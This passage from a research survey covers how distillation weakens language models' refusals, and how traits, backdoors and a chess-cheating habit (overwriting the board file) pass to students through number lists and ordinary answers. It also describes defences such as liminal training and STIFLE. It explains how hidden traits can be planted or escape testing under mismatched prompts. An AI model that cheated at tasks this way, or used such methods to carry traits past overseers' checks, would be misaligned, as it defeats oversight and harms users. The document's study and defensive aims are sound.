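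The most useful test for forgetting is to fine-tune the same student on the same data without a teacher. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, did this with three small chat models that already refused most harmful requests. The training data were 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. Distillation put half the weight on matching the probabilities of a larger model from the same family. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model answered. The last column is for distillation without chat markers, the special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins.

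| Student and test | Before | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled | Distilled without chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 34.9 |

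Distillation on harmless data made every student less safe. For Qwen, and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, fine-tuning without a teacher did just as much damage, which points to forgetting. For Llama, distillation did roughly twice as much damage as fine-tuning, or more, so the teacher's probabilities must have contributed. Budathoki and colleagues did not report how often the teachers answered harmful requests, so it is unclear whether the Llama student inherited a weakness or just changed more.

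Training without the chat markers preserved most refusals, even though the tests included the markers. It also preserved the direction in Gemma's internal activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The cosine similarity (1 means no change) between this direction before and after training was 0.99 without markers and 0.53 with them. Part of this protection may come from the model learning less without the markers. Gemma's score on ordinary instructions rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with markers but only to 23.6 without them.

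Even training on refusals can weaken a model's refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned smaller models on those responses. On a separate test, Gemma-2-2B's share of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, compared with 3.1% for the teacher. Qwen3-8B's share rose from 5.7% to 8.3%, and Llama-3-8B's small rise could be due to chance.

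All three students also became worse at school mathematics, which suggests that the training overwrote more than refusals. The content of the answers also mattered. About a third of them carefully discussed sensitive subjects instead of simply refusing, and removing these reduced or reversed the damage. A student that learns from such answers may become willing to discuss the subject without learning the teacher's judgement about where to stop.

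If forgetting is the main problem, limiting how far the parameters move should help. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Slow Tuning and Low-Entropy Masking for Safe Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, using small models trained on GPT-3.5's reasoning. Ordinary distillation cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's share of safe answers from 55% to 16%. Their method limits the total parameter change after each pass over the data and skips the half of the reasoning tokens that the student already predicts most confidently. With this method, 69% of the model's answers were safe.

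Average accuracy on reasoning tasks was nearly as high as with ordinary distillation, at 52.9% compared with 54.6%. However, accuracy on the kind of problem used in training was 36.0% instead of 64.5%, so one drawback was learning less from the teacher. The safety test had only 80 prompts, and such scores can make a weak model look safer than it is. Before distillation, BLOOM-1.1B answered barely 2% of the reasoning questions correctly, yet 71% of its responses counted as safe.

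### Repair after distillation

The most direct repair is more fine-tuning. In the 2025 study of DeepSeek's students in Chinese, after training on about 50,000 further examples covering safety and reasoning, refusals rose from 59.4% to 66.9% and harmful answers fell from 3.1% to 1.6%, while scores on a coding test dropped slightly. But this kind of training can itself cause forgetting, and people who download a distilled model usually do not have the data to check what it has lost.

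Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, proposed a more constrained method. It needs pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompt, and some unrelated "proxy" text to stand in for the missing distillation data. Starting from the student's parameters $\theta_0$, it looks for new parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{proxy}}\big[\Psi(x)\big] + \beta\,L_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

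$\Psi$ measures how far the model's predictions on the proxy text have moved, and the last term penalises large changes to the parameters. The middle term teaches the new behaviour. For a good response $g$ and a bad response $b$ it is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log P(g) - 0.1\,\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P(g)/(1-P(g))}{P(b)/(1-P(b))}\right)$$

where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $P$ is adjusted for the length of the response. The first part makes the good response more likely, and the second widens its lead over the bad one.

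Shubham and colleagues approximate the solution with a single step:

$$\theta \approx \theta_0 - \beta\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{pref}}(\theta_0)$$

The matrix $G$ measures how strongly parameter changes affect predictions on the proxy text. Suppose the preference gradient is 1 in two directions, $\lambda$ is 1, and $G$ is 9 in the first direction and 0 in the second. The step is $0.1\beta$ in the first and $\beta$ in the second, so most of the change happens where it affects the model's other predictions least.

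They tested the method on students distilled from a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, using statements about everyday ethics and questions that invite common misconceptions. For instance, a good response is that fortune cookies come from San Francisco, and a bad one is that they come from China. Lower log-odds scores are better. The table gives results for the proxy text that generally produced larger gains. They repaired each behaviour separately.

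| Student | Ethics, before → after | Perplexity after ethics repair | Truthfulness, before → after | Perplexity after truthfulness repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 120M | −3.36 → −3.60 | 26.54 → 26.71 | 6.55 → 6.39 | 26.54 → 26.58 |
| GPT-2 340M | −3.57 → −3.81 | 19.20 → 19.50 | 5.71 → 5.62 | 19.20 → 19.31 |
| GPT-2 760M | −3.51 → −3.81 | 16.49 → 16.71 | 6.29 → 5.99 | 16.49 → 16.38 |

Across both proxy texts, the ethics scores improved by 5.3% to 8.6% and the truthfulness scores by 1.6% to 4.8%. Perplexity rose by at most 1.56%. Qwen students with up to 1.2 billion parameters improved by similar amounts, and their perplexity rose by no more than 0.35%.

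These percentages are hard to interpret because they are percentages of a logarithm. The largest truthfulness gain among the GPT-2 students, from 6.29 to 5.99, divides the odds by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. But if a positive score means that the model favours the false answer, as the direction of improvement implies, a score of 5.99 still means odds of about 400 to 1 in favour of the false answer. Shubham and colleagues scored only prepared responses, so a model could improve on this measure and still write the same false answers. Perplexity is an average over many words, so it could miss the loss of a particular skill.

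They also reported no scores for the teachers or undistilled students. Small GPT-2 models are often wrong about common misconceptions however they are trained, so the repair may correct faults that distillation did not cause.

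## Traits passed on through number sequences

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student model could pick up its teacher's preference for owls from lists of seemingly random numbers the teacher had generated. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. A developer can check a teacher's sentences for faults by reading them, but lists of numbers have no readable content to check.

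### The owl experiment

The teacher is a chat model that researchers have told, through a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the user's messages), that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The researchers ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any answer containing something other than numbers and separators. The student is the same chat model without the owl prompt. After fine-tuning on thousands of these lists, it names the owl as its favourite animal more often than before, and more often than a control student trained on lists from a model without the prompt.

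Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, only preferences for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes transferred. The teacher and student also had to share a base model, since a preference for owls did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to Qwen.

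Other kinds of training data can also transmit traits. Cloud and colleagues used computer code and written reasoning. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, added lists of colours, minerals and people's names, as well as summaries of news stories. Every kind of data transmitted at least some preferences, but the strength varied a great deal. With the news summaries, when the teacher's favourite animal was the whale, students named it almost 100% of the time, but a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

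It is also unclear exactly what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in these studies always like the chosen animal, so the experiments cannot distinguish a preference for owls, for example, from a general tendency to mention them. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), training often raised the probability of the teacher's trait or a related one, so a check for the teacher's exact trait could miss part of what the student learned.

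### Why imitation pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that makes the effect less mysterious. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\Delta$. For an input $x$, let the matrix $J$ record how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The outputs of the two models then differ by approximately

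$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta) - f(x;\theta_0) \approx J\Delta$$

The student trains to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes its parameters by

$$\delta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\Delta$$

The dot product of the two changes is positive if they point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in opposite ones. Here it is

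$$\Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's change. Their inner product is zero only if that change did not alter the teacher's outputs on $x$. The derivation works for any input, whether it is text about owls, a number sequence or random noise. With cross-entropy loss, there is an extra matrix between the two copies of $J$, but it cannot make the result negative either. If the student trains on sampled text, the result holds on average.

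The guarantee covers only the overall direction of the student's step, so individual parameters can still move the wrong way. Suppose a model has two parameters, the teacher's change is $(1, 2)$, and the output on some number prompt has sensitivities $(3, -1)$ to them. Then $J\Delta = 1$, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the student's step is $(0.3, -0.1)$. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is 0.1, which is positive, as guaranteed. But the second parameter has moved away from the teacher's value, so a trait that depended mostly on that parameter would weaken.

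The conclusion is stronger if the teacher's own change was a single gradient step on a loss that measures the trait. $\Delta$ then points straight down the slope of that loss, so the student's step also lowers the loss, or at least does not raise it. The theorem does not cover real training, which takes thousands of steps. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with small networks in which the two directions stayed aligned throughout training.

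The argument fails if the teacher and student do not start from the same parameters. Their outputs then differ for many reasons besides the trait, and the student's sensitivities differ from the teacher's. The theorem therefore does not cover born-again networks, which start from new random parameters. However, developers of language models often fine-tune the teacher and student from the same base model.

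Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect on handwritten digits, in a design that *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) sets out formally. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra "ghost" outputs that have no task. The teacher trains only on the digit outputs, but its ghost outputs also change because they depend on the same earlier layers. A student with the same starting parameters as the teacher then learns to match the teacher's ghost outputs, using only random noise as input. Afterwards it can recognise digits, although it trained on no pictures of them. Hinton and colleagues' student had also learned to recognise a digit missing from its training data, the 3, but it had trained on pictures of other digits.

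The owl experiment does not quite fit the theorem. A teacher with an owl prompt has the same parameters as the student, so $\Delta$ is zero. The argument applies only if the prompt acts like a small change to the model.

### Where the signal is in the numbers

One early explanation was that models link certain numbers to certain animals by chance. A language model computes each token's logit from an internal vector with a few thousand entries, but its vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. The tokens cannot all have independent directions in that space, so raising the logit of one also raises the logits of some unrelated ones. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues call such pairs, for example "owl" and "087", entangled tokens. A teacher that prefers owls would produce "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same would become more likely to produce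 "owl".

They tested this without any fine-tuning, by telling Qwen2.5-7B in its system prompt that it loved a particular number. When the number was 23, the probability that the model named the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. This prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning had worked for seven. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also more common in the corresponding training lists.

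If rare tokens carry the signal, removing them should block it. Zur and colleagues stopped the teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%. For owls in GPT-4.1 nano, this reduced the success rate of subliminal learning from 60% to about 28% but did not eliminate the effect.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that subliminal learning does not depend on entangled tokens, since it persisted after they removed the entangled numbers. It also persisted when the teacher always wrote its most probable token, so the student does not need to reconstruct the teacher's small probabilities from many random samples. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, add that a simple link between tokens would also make a student say "cat" when asked other questions about animals, yet students never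 name the cat as their least favourite animal.

Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to what they call divergence tokens. They took a list written by a cat-loving teacher and checked what teachers with other favourite animals would have written at each position. The teachers would have chosen different tokens at only about 5% to 18% of positions. Two continuations are almost equally likely there, so a slight bias can change the choice.

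The preference still transferred when the loss covered only the divergence tokens, but there was little or no transfer when it covered only the other tokens. Schrodi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a single early layer of the student was enough to transfer the preference. Divergence tokens show which parts of the data matter, but they do not explain how choosing one number over another leads to a preference for cats.

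### A single direction in the activations

Blank and colleagues propose that the owl prompt works like a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activations that shifts its behaviour. They calculated one by averaging the difference that the prompt makes:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{owl prompt},x) - h(\text{neutral prompt},x)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the model's activation and $x$ is a number prompt. A second vector, $v_{\text{student}}$, is the average difference between the student's activations before and after fine-tuning, with a neutral prompt both times. During training, this shift became closely aligned with the teacher's vector. For a control student trained on neutral lists, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

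To test whether the vector causes the transfer, the researchers removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote the lists. The owl or cat prompt was still there, but students of this teacher acquired almost none of the preference. Replacing the prompt with the vector produced lists that did transmit the preference. Undoing the student's change along $v_{\text{student}}$ removed more than half of the trait but left a substantial part, so the vector is a major part of what the student learns, but not all of it.

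This account also helps predict which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues steered Qwen directly with vectors for 16 animals. Subliminal learning generally worked better for the animals where steering worked better, with a correlation of 0.75. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's stated preference, and students did not acquire those preferences either. Students even learned random vectors from teachers steered with them, but no trait appeared because these vectors had no recognisable meaning.

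A steering vector has both meaningful and accidental effects. In one model, the owl vector produces talk about owls and also happens to make certain numbers slightly more likely. The filter removes mentions of owls, but the student can still reduce its loss on the numbers by learning the vector, and it then acquires the preference for owls too. In another model, the owl vector would affect the numbers differently. When Blank and colleagues steered the OLMo model with its own trait vectors, it became worse at predicting number lists from a Qwen teacher with the same traits. An OLMo student would therefore not reduce its loss on those lists by learning to prefer owls, which explains why transfer fails between models.

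*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) tested the role of accidental connections by adding random noise to a model's parameters and using the noisy version as both teacher and student. Transfer became substantially stronger, though the noise barely changed the model's preferences. Morgulis and Hewitt (*Subliminal Steering*, 2026) give more direct evidence that numbers can encode a vector. They steered a teacher with a known vector, then froze a fresh copy of the model and trained only one new vector to fit the teacher's lists. The new vector was very similar to the original. When they added it to the model at high strength, the model began to repeat hidden messages such as "AI is superior to humans".

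This recovery did not work for teachers with an ordinary system prompt. The ordinary students of steered teachers also rarely stated the longer messages, although those messages had become more probable. Morgulis and Hewitt suggest that the student's earlier safety training prevents it from stating the message.

### The role of LoRA and Adam

Most of these experiments change only a small part of the student. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original parameter matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

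$$W = W_0 + \frac{a}{r}\,BA$$

If $W_0$ is a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix, then $B$ is $4{,}096 \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times 4{,}096$. The rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be, and $a$ scales its size. At rank 8, the correction has 65,536 adjustable values, compared with nearly 17 million in the full matrix.

Nief and colleagues found that transfer rose with the rank of the correction and then fell. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8, while those for eagles, owls and wolves peaked at rank 64. None of them transferred under full fine-tuning, when all the parameters could change. At ranks below 64, the single strongest direction in the correction reproduced most of the effect. A likely reason is that a small correction cannot learn every detail of the teacher's number choices, so one general shift towards the teacher is an efficient way to imitate it. Full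 fine-tuning offers many other ways to fit the same numbers.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also matters. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Suppose one parameter has gradients of about 100 that keep changing sign, and another has a steady gradient of 0.01. In plain gradient descent, the first parameter's steps are 10,000 times larger, so a learning rate low enough to keep the first stable leaves the second almost where it started. Adam makes their steps similar in size, and the second parameter's steps add up while the first's largely cancel.

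Blank and colleagues found something similar in language models. The gradients on the teacher's lists had a weak but consistent component along the teacher's vector. With plain gradient descent, a few LoRA parameters with very large gradients outweighed this component, and the student fitted the lists about as well as with Adam but did not acquire the trait. This is odd, because the theorem assumes plain gradient descent and loses its guarantee when an optimiser rescales each parameter separately. However, the theorem only guarantees the direction of a step, not that the step is large enough to matter.

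Subliminal learning does not strictly require LoRA or Adam. Morgulis and Hewitt obtained transfer without LoRA and, separately, without Adam by using steered teachers, which give a stronger signal than prompted ones. Their teachers also influenced Llama and Phi students, where prompted teachers had failed. They cite another experiment where subliminal learning occurred at every LoRA rank once the learning rate and amount of data suited that rank. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce the result with plain gradient descent. Calling subliminal learning a "LoRA artifact" therefore seems too strong, but full fine-tuning with a modest amount of data is clearly less likely to transmit a trait.

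### Transfer without a shared start

Brockers and colleagues returned to the network with ghost outputs to test which parts of the teacher and student have to match. They gave the student new random values in one layer at a time. With new values in the hidden layers, the student still learned to recognise digits by training on noise, provided there were enough ghost outputs. This worked even when the student had one layer more or fewer than the teacher, or a convolutional design. With new random values in the digit output layer, the student's accuracy stayed at chance.

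Each ghost output is a fixed weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. A student with the same ghost output weights can match the teacher's ghost outputs on many noise images only by developing similar activations. The digit output layer, which the student also shares with the teacher, then converts those activations into the right answers. The teacher and student therefore need the same output weights, but their earlier layers can differ.

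The amount of training also matters. With a single ghost output, a large supply of noise images raised the student's accuracy to about 83%. With only 1,000 noise images in each pass, accuracy never exceeded about 29%, however many extra outputs were added. Even when the student and teacher shared every starting parameter, the transfer collapsed in networks with a very wide last hidden layer, as the output weights drifted during training.

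Language models have no separate ghost outputs, because the same final layer produces both numbers and animal names. Brockers and colleagues suggest that models from one family could have compatible final layers even if their other layers differ, in which case a trait might pass between models of different sizes. They leave open whether this happens, and experiments so far with number lists across model families suggest that it does not.

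### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a one-sentence prompt can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complicated traits, using Qwen models with 9 to 35 billion parameters. The table gives the main results.

| Trait | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary function, R² | 0.27 (linear formula) | 0.38 | 0.92 |
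| Counting letters, % correct | 27.3 (before training) | 59.8 | 95.2 |
| French after a female name, % | 0.0 (male names) | 23.5 | 95.5 |
| Cheating at chess, % of games | 10.9 (before training) | 58.3 | nearly 100 |

The arbitrary function turns four numbers into four others and came from a small neural network with random parameters, so no language model could have been trained on it before. The teacher learned it from 50,000 examples and then generated continuations of word lists and answers to general instructions. Dubiński and colleagues removed everything containing digits or task-related words. Students trained on the teacher's 32 highest probabilities at each position, after the same filtering.

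R² is the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the predictions explain. The student's R² of 0.38 is higher than that of the best linear formula, so the student had learned some of the function's curvature. When the student trained on the teacher's text without the probabilities, it learned to answer with four numbers, but its R² was zero. With two other random functions, the students did worse, reaching 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formulas.

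The letter-counting student learned only from the text of the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. Learning may have been easier because the model could already count letters to some extent. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.8% before training on a Qwen teacher's answers and 9.5% after, even though direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%.

These two skills are a problem for the idea that a single steering vector explains everything. Dubiński and colleagues trained a vector directly on each task. On the arbitrary function, the vector matched the student's R² of 0.39. But when they added 0.5 to each input, the vector's R² fell to 0.11 and the student's only to 0.29. A single vector may describe the traits Blank and colleagues studied well, since those came from a prompt, but a student of a fine-tuned teacher can evidently learn more than one vector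 captures.

For the backdoor, the teacher learned to answer in French when the prompt included a female name and in English otherwise. It then wrote number lists, and three students trained on its probabilities. They answered in French 23.5% of the time after female names, and never after male names or without a name. The rate after female names ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across the three students. It was still 20.2% for names not in the teacher's training data.

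In the chess test, the model plays a strong chess program and can win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the file that stores the board. A steering vector made the teacher cheat in nearly every game. Students trained on its probabilities over 100,000 number lists cheated in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%. Students of teachers with random steering vectors, or with none, cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers alone does not explain the cheating. Each student played only 64 games, but all three students of the cheating teacher cheated far more often than the controls.

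The French backdoor passed to these students under favourable conditions. Dubiński and colleagues kept only the half of the lists that were most characteristic of the teacher, gave the student the teacher's probabilities, and restricted LoRA to the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. When they applied LoRA of the same rank to all layers, French answers never exceeded 1%.

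A student trained on text alone also acquired the backdoor, but it needed 4.5 million lists and reached at most 17.0%. It gave no French answers to female names until it had seen about 3.4 million lists. An ordinary run of sequence distillation would have ended long before that. In some other set-ups, the trigger raised the probability of French without producing a French answer. A student that never shows the triggered behaviour may therefore still have moved part of the way towards the backdoor.

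### How much of a teacher's compliance transfers

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's weakened refusal of harmful requests passes to a student. In two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, they found the direction in the activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and subtracted it to create a teacher that refuses less. They then trained a student, starting from the same original model, on this teacher's answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. For comparison, they trained a control student on the original model's answers to the same prompts.

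The transfer ratio compares the two changes:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student of weakened teacher} - \text{control student}}{\text{weakened teacher} - \text{normal teacher}}$$

Each term is the percentage of 100 harmful requests that the model answered. A ratio of 1 means the student inherited the whole weakness.

| Strength of weakening | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Qwen ratio | Llama teacher | Llama student | Llama ratio |
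|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | – | 1 | 2 | – |
| 0.10 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 | 14 | 1 | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 | 45 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 | 94 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 | 97 | 33 | 0.32 |

As the teacher's weakness increased, Qwen students inherited a larger share of it. Llama students inherited almost none until their teacher answered nearly every harmful request. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's refusals are more firmly established, but they have not tested this. At the highest strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were garbled, so the ratio of 0.25 is more reliable than the ratio of 0.32.

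Fine-tuning on harmless answers can weaken refusals by itself, and the earlier experiments on refusals did not settle how much of the damage came from the teacher. In the control students, this fine-tuning raised the rate by only one or two points, so most of the damage depended on the teacher. The evidence for a hidden signal is still weaker than in the owl experiment, because the training data were ordinary answers and a teacher that refuses less may also sound more compliant when it answers harmless questions. Unlike Dubiński and colleagues in their work on chess, König and colleagues did not test teachers steered in random directions, so any large disturbance of the teacher might have had a similar effect.

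### How easily the effect disappears

Small changes to the experiment can stop the trait from passing to the student. Schrodi and colleagues found that rewording the number prompts was usually enough, even when the biased teacher did the rewording. Mixing number lists from a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher with the same favourite animal also suppressed most of the transfer. This fits the steering-vector account, because the two models' vectors affect the numbers differently.

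The system prompt at test time also matters. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on lists from a teacher that preferred wolves, using the standard prompt that introduces the model as Qwen, one that introduces it as ChatGPT, or no system prompt. The table shows how often each student, trained with rank-32 LoRA, mentioned the wolf when asked about its favourite animal.

| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
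|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

In each column, the student tested with its own training prompt mentioned the wolf most often. The student trained as ChatGPT almost always chose the wolf when prompted as ChatGPT and almost never when prompted as Qwen. The word "Qwen" had become something like a trigger. Most of the preference for cats or eagles remained when Nief and colleagues switched on the LoRA correction only at that word, but it largely disappeared when they switched the correction on everywhere except that word.

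This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to plant a trait, but it also makes a trait harder to find, because a tester who uses a different system prompt from the one in training could see no sign of it. Egan and colleagues similarly found that preferences learned from written reasoning showed up more clearly when the test questions also asked for reasoning.

### Defences

Several defences work if the developer already knows the trait. Inoculation prompting adds the teacher's trait-inducing prompt to the student's training examples. The student can then reproduce the numbers by following the prompt, which requires less change to its own preferences, and the developer removes the prompt after training. Leaving the divergence tokens out of the loss mostly prevents transfer. Removing the trait's direction also works. Blank and colleagues found this almost completely successful when applied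 to the teacher and more than 50% successful when applied to the finished student.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, developed a method that does not require knowing the trait. Their "liminal training" adds a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda(t)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{student})$$

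The weight $\lambda$ is 1 during the first of three passes over the data and then falls steadily to zero. The method was tested on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The next table gives the average percentage-point change in the probability of naming the teacher's animal and, for models trained on worked solutions, in accuracy on school mathematics.

| Training | Animal, number lists | Animal, worked solutions | Mathematics |
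|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral teacher | +0.03 | −0.17 | +25.2 |
| Biased teacher | +3.0 | +3.32 | +23.0 |
| Biased teacher, liminal training | +0.2 | +0.85 | +22.2 |

On average, the penalty removed most of the trait and kept nearly all of the improvement in mathematics, but Gemma still gained 4.14 points of animal preference from the worked solutions, and Llama lost 7.3 points of its mathematical improvement. Applying the penalty at the end of training worked less well than applying it at the start, apparently because the model had already acquired the trait. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried Schrodi and colleagues' simpler remedy of rewording the prompts, but it is not dependable, because the trait still transferred in many cases.

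Egan and colleagues' method, called STIFLE, tries to discover an unknown trait. It has one suspect teacher write several data sets on different tasks, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the student on each. The trait should change every copy in much the same way, while the skills needed for each task should vary. Write $\bar\Delta$ for the average change in the parameters and $S$ for the matrix of variances and covariances between the copies. The estimated trait direction is

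$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

When the trait and the skills vary independently, this amounts to dividing the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose the change in the trait direction has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01, while the change in a general skill direction has an average of 5 and a variance of 4. Before the division, the skill's value is five times the trait's. After it, the trait's value is 100 and the skill's is 1.25, so the trait's is 80 times larger.

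Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B students with ten data sets per animal. They estimated the direction from nine students and removed it from the tenth. For every task they evaluated, they found a removal strength that suppressed the animal preference and left task performance about the same. When they pushed the student much further along the direction, it began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would reveal the hidden trait to a developer.

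The method always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no trait, so a developer has to inspect the result before removing anything. A skill that every task uses equally would look just like a trait. Egan and colleagues also tested only animal preferences, and they used the same system prompt to generate all ten data sets. A backdoor may affect some data sets much more than others, a case they leave for future work.

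## Behaviour passed on through correct answers

A teacher's preference for owls passes to a student through lists of numbers mainly when the two share a base model, and few developers train on such lists. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) studied something closer to ordinary distillation. They trained smaller models, with different base models, on a large model's correct answers to science questions. The students generally got better at such questions but also picked up their teacher's attitude to risking harm to people. Tang and Yen call this imprinting, a lasting shift in a student's behaviour that depends on which teacher wrote its training answers.

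### Making two teachers from one model

Tang and Yen made two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one more likely to accept harm to people and one more likely to avoid it. The training material was only 22 unfinished sentences, each with two possible endings. One sentence concerns a change with a 2% chance of injury. The speaker holds the change back until the risk is gone in the harm-avoiding ending, and decides that 2% is low enough to go ahead in the harm-accepting one.

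The method resembles adversarial training for images, except that it alters the model's internal activations instead of its input. For each unfinished sentence $x$, it finds the alteration $\delta^*$, within a limit $\epsilon$, that makes the unwanted ending $u$ most likely. It then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the model still produces the wanted ending $w$:

$$\min_\theta\ -\log P_\theta(w\mid x,\delta^*), \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \log P_\theta(u\mid x,\delta)$$

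Swapping $w$ and $u$ produces the opposite teacher.

In an earlier pilot, Tang and Yen trained the model to agree or disagree with statements about personality. The model then accepted more harm, but training on statements unrelated to safety or personality reproduced 59% to 68% of that shift. Most of the shift therefore came from the format, so they switched to training on sentence endings and added a control teacher trained on neutral habits, such as recording distances in metres or feet.

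A test from *ManagerBench* (2025) measured the teachers' attitudes by making them choose between reaching a business goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. In one scenario, an AI system running a delivery fleet can halve delivery times but would create a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Harm avoidance is the share of such scenarios in which the model rejects the harmful option. Other scenarios put only property at risk, and pragmatism is the share of those in which the model pursues the business goal. A model that always chose the cautious option would score 100% for harm avoidance and 0% for pragmatism.

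Harm avoidance was 50.6% in the original Qwen3-32B, 24.9% in the harm-accepting teacher, 56.3% in the harm-avoiding teacher and 48.6% in the control. Most of the difference between the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers therefore came from the drop in the harm-accepting teacher's score. The teachers' scores on general knowledge and their refusals of harmful requests did not change significantly.

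All four models then answered 16,364 science and reasoning questions, showing their steps. Tang and Yen kept a question only if every model had answered it correctly at least once, and took each model's first correct answer. This left 6,943 questions, with matching sets of correct answers from the original model and the two altered teachers. The students were Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B.

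### How the students chose

The table shows each student's harm avoidance in per cent, before distillation and after training on one teacher's answers.

| Student | Before | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 |

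Tang and Yen repeated the training for Qwen and Granite with two more random seeds. The runs in the table had the largest gaps between the students of the two altered teachers. Over three seeds, the gap averaged 23.2 points for Qwen and 19.6 for Granite, or 74% and 62% of the 31.4-point difference between the teachers. König and colleagues measured at most 61% transfer of weakened refusals, even though their teachers and students shared a base model.

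Test scores would not have revealed the difference. Qwen's accuracy on unseen science questions rose from 36.5% to between 54.8% and 57.9%, whichever teacher it had. Comparing harm avoidance before and after distillation would not have raised much alarm either. No student of the harm-accepting teacher became significantly less harm-avoiding, and Ministral became more harm-avoiding. Harm avoidance improved much more in students of the original Qwen3-32B, and the damage is visible only in comparison with them.

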